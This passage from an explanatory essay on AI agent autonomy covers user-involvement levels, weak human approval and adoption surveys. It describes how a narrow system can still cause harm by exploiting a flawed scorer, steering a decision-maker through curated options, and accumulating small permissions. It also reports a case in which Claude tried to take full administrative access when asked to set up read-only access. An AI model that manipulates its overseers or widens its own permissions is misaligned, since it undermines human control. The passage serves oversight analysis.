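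The best combination also depends on the model. In Liu's tests, reflection lowered a small model's score from 28.4 to 21.2 but raised a larger one's from 36.9 to 44.1. These were single runs of 100 questions, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, a designer who upgraded the model without retesting could keep the wrong setting. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a more capable model, every combination tested scored about the same.

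### The user's role

The procedure determines how much the system may choose, which leaves open how much people should be involved. Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role:

- An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent, and can take over its work.
- A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent runs the task.
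- An approver deals with problems that the agent can't solve alone and signs off consequential actions.
- An observer can read the logs and switch the agent off.

The town's assistant could control its whole search whether a clerk directs it, approves each answer before a resident sees it, or only reads the logs.

Feng and colleagues also propose a test that resembles the release procedure in reverse. The agent first attempts the tasks without help. If it falls short of a set success rate, the testers add approvals, then advice, then closer involvement, until it reaches that rate. This finds the least help the agent needs to reach the rate, but it doesn't account for the effort of helping or the harm an agent might do while succeeding. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body certify each agent's maximum level of autonomy, and that developers renew the certificate when the agent's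 tools or surroundings change.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) placed 30 widely used products on this scale. Ordinary chat assistants were at the lower three levels. The five agents that operate a web browser left the user as an approver or observer, and two of them offered no way to intervene during a task. Many business agents were at a lower level during setup, when people made most of the decisions, than in operation, when the agents might act without anyone's involvement whenever an email arrived or a record changed. The index left out products with little autonomy, so it can't show how common the higher levels are.

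### Approval that catches little

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a scheme close to the release procedure, taken from a practitioner's article. The article recommends letting an agent perform a type of action alone once people approve about 95 per cent of its requests unchanged, except that irreversible actions always need approval. It gives no measurements to support the 95 per cent threshold.

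An approval rate is poor evidence of reliability if people approve without looking. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of that coding agent approved 97 per cent of its requests to run commands or take other actions, so a typical action would already pass the 95 per cent test. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 per cent of the time, while an automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Their rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was promoting the classifier, but the gap is still very large.

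*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, supports the same conclusion. Among those who carefully read most or all of an agent's code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions this way, even though checks matter more when agents have more autonomy.

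If reviewers approve proposals without checking them, the system has more autonomy than the policy states. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and occasionally inserting a faulty proposal to see whether they notice. A designer can also ask reviewers fewer questions and make each one easier to judge. Claude Code's users rejected 3 per cent of requests for single actions but 39 per cent of the plans it showed them. Some of those rejections were probably matters of taste, but the users were clearly reading the plans.

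### Ways a narrow choice can do harm

The assistant's invented disclosure rates rise with each kind of choice except stopping. A system with very little choice can still do serious harm in at least four ways, although designers often assume that less choice means less risk.

It can exploit a flawed scorer, as best-of-16 does when the scorer overrates dangerous drafts.

A system that only suggests options can also steer the person who chooses. Suppose a council officer ranks 20 possible sites for a car park in a consistent order, but the system picks only three to show the officer. The system can get any of the officer's top 18 sites chosen by showing it alongside two that the officer likes less. The officer makes the final decision but has hardly any control over the result. This can happen without bad intent, because a scorer trained on which suggestions people accept could learn to build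 such menus. Karnofsky's tool AI, which only advises, would have the same power.

Small permissions add up over many calls. An agent that may pay invoices of up to $50 without review can spend $100,000 in a night by paying 2,000 of them. The limit has to apply to total spending as well as to each payment.

Finally, one permitted action may be impossible to undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million actions by its customers' agents and estimated that 0.8 per cent of them, or about 8,000, were irreversible. One example is sending an email to a customer. A system that can only choose whether to send each message has one bit of choice per message, which is enough to take an irreversible action.

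Restricting scope is a more dependable protection than restricting choice, because it works whatever the system is trying to do. If the assistant's login only permits reading, it can't delete the register of by-laws, whether it tries to because of a bad scorer, an instruction hidden in a document or a plan of its own. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes firms using several such limits. One agent investigates faults in live systems but can only write a report for an engineer. Others make their changes in an isolated copy of the system, where automatic checks run before any change reaches the real one.

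Scope limits can fail too. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing records and tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier stopped it, but an agent that can grant permissions can undo its own limits. Reading can also cause harm, as with the closed files in the archive.

For the town, narrowing the scope would change the answer more than any adjustment to the assistant's choices. Suppose a clerk removes the closed files from the index and misses one in a hundred. Every disclosure rate in the table then falls to a hundredth of its value and every threshold rises a hundredfold, so full autonomy stays best until a disclosure costs $2,000 instead of $20. A designer should therefore restrict scope before measuring what each choice is worth.

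### What deployed agents may do

Most deployed agents in 2025 had little choice. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 development teams between April and November 2025 and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in use or on trial. In 16 of the 20 case studies, people had set the workflow in advance. For example, one agent that prepares insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks, and has freedom only within each stage. Among the surveyed systems, 68 per cent took fewer than ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent took fewer than five. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without constraints, and only in an isolated environment. The samples came largely from the researchers' own networks, so the percentages are rough.

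Later figures show more agents in use and, in some places, more autonomy. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40 per cent of respondents from large companies were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, while smaller companies stayed at 22 per cent. In November, *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own. However, a June survey of 1,100 technology workers found that most organisations still limited their agents' autonomy (*Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, Salivio, 2026). These surveys may not conflict, since a system that can act on its own may be allowed to do very little.

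Usage records are better evidence, though they cover only one company's products. In data Anthropic published in February 2026, new users of Claude Code let it act without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9 per cent of turns versus 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. Among agents run by Anthropic's customers in general, 73 per cent of actions appeared to involve a human in some way.

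Few of these limits seem to be based on tests of what each choice is worth. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing, planning and security work. Differences between developers explained 28 per cent of the variation, and differences between activities explained only 2 per cent. If developers had set autonomy by measuring gains and harms, the activity should have explained much more of the variation.

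### Competition and delay

Gwern argues that economic competition will remove limits like these. Customers pay for results, people are slow, and a firm that waits for human approval will lose business to one that doesn't.

Waiting for approvals can severely delay an agent. Suppose an agent takes 60 steps of five seconds each. It finishes in 5 minutes without approvals, but takes 125 minutes if it waits two minutes for approval at every step. A model ten times faster would finish in 30 seconds without approvals but would still need more than two hours with them, so the pressure to remove approvals grows as models get faster. Most of the delay can be removed without granting full autonomy. With only two approvals, the original agent would take 9 minutes, which achieves 97 per cent of the time saving from removing all approvals.

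The usual reply is that unreliability and legal liability hold firms back, because they have to pay for their agents' mistakes. The 2025 evidence mostly supports this. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 38 per cent of builders named technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority. Compliance came first for 17 per cent and governance for 3 per cent, so unreliability seems to have been a bigger obstacle than legal concerns. Speed mattered less than Gwern's argument suggests, since 66 per cent of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond and were competing with people who took far longer.

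In 2026 the evidence became more mixed. In August, Anthropic stopped asking for approval of each action by default in Claude Code on most of its plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. A classifier now decides which actions to block. Teams and businesses that adopted this mode completed about 25 per cent more proposed code changes, although the most productive teams may have adopted it first. Users were already starting a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skipped approvals. Gwern predicted much of this, but not that Anthropic would also present the change as safer than the approvals it replaced.

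Over the same summer, other firms became more cautious. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports two surveys of companies that use autonomous agents. The share that let agents change live systems based on automatic tests alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75 per cent in July to 56 per cent in August. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 per cent. The surveys had different, self-selected respondents, and only 140 took part in August, so the real change may be much smaller. But the firms had good reason to be cautious, since 61 per cent of those that test their systems before release had seen at least one pass its tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year.

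An IBM survey of 1,667 executives between April and June found both pressures. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* reports that 48 per cent said agents act across their workflows, and 75 per cent said governance, risk or compliance had delayed action by AI.

So far, competition seems to be removing approvals for frequent, easily reversed actions, especially in programming, where automatic tests catch many mistakes. Approvals for rare and consequential actions have lasted better, partly because they cause little delay. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.
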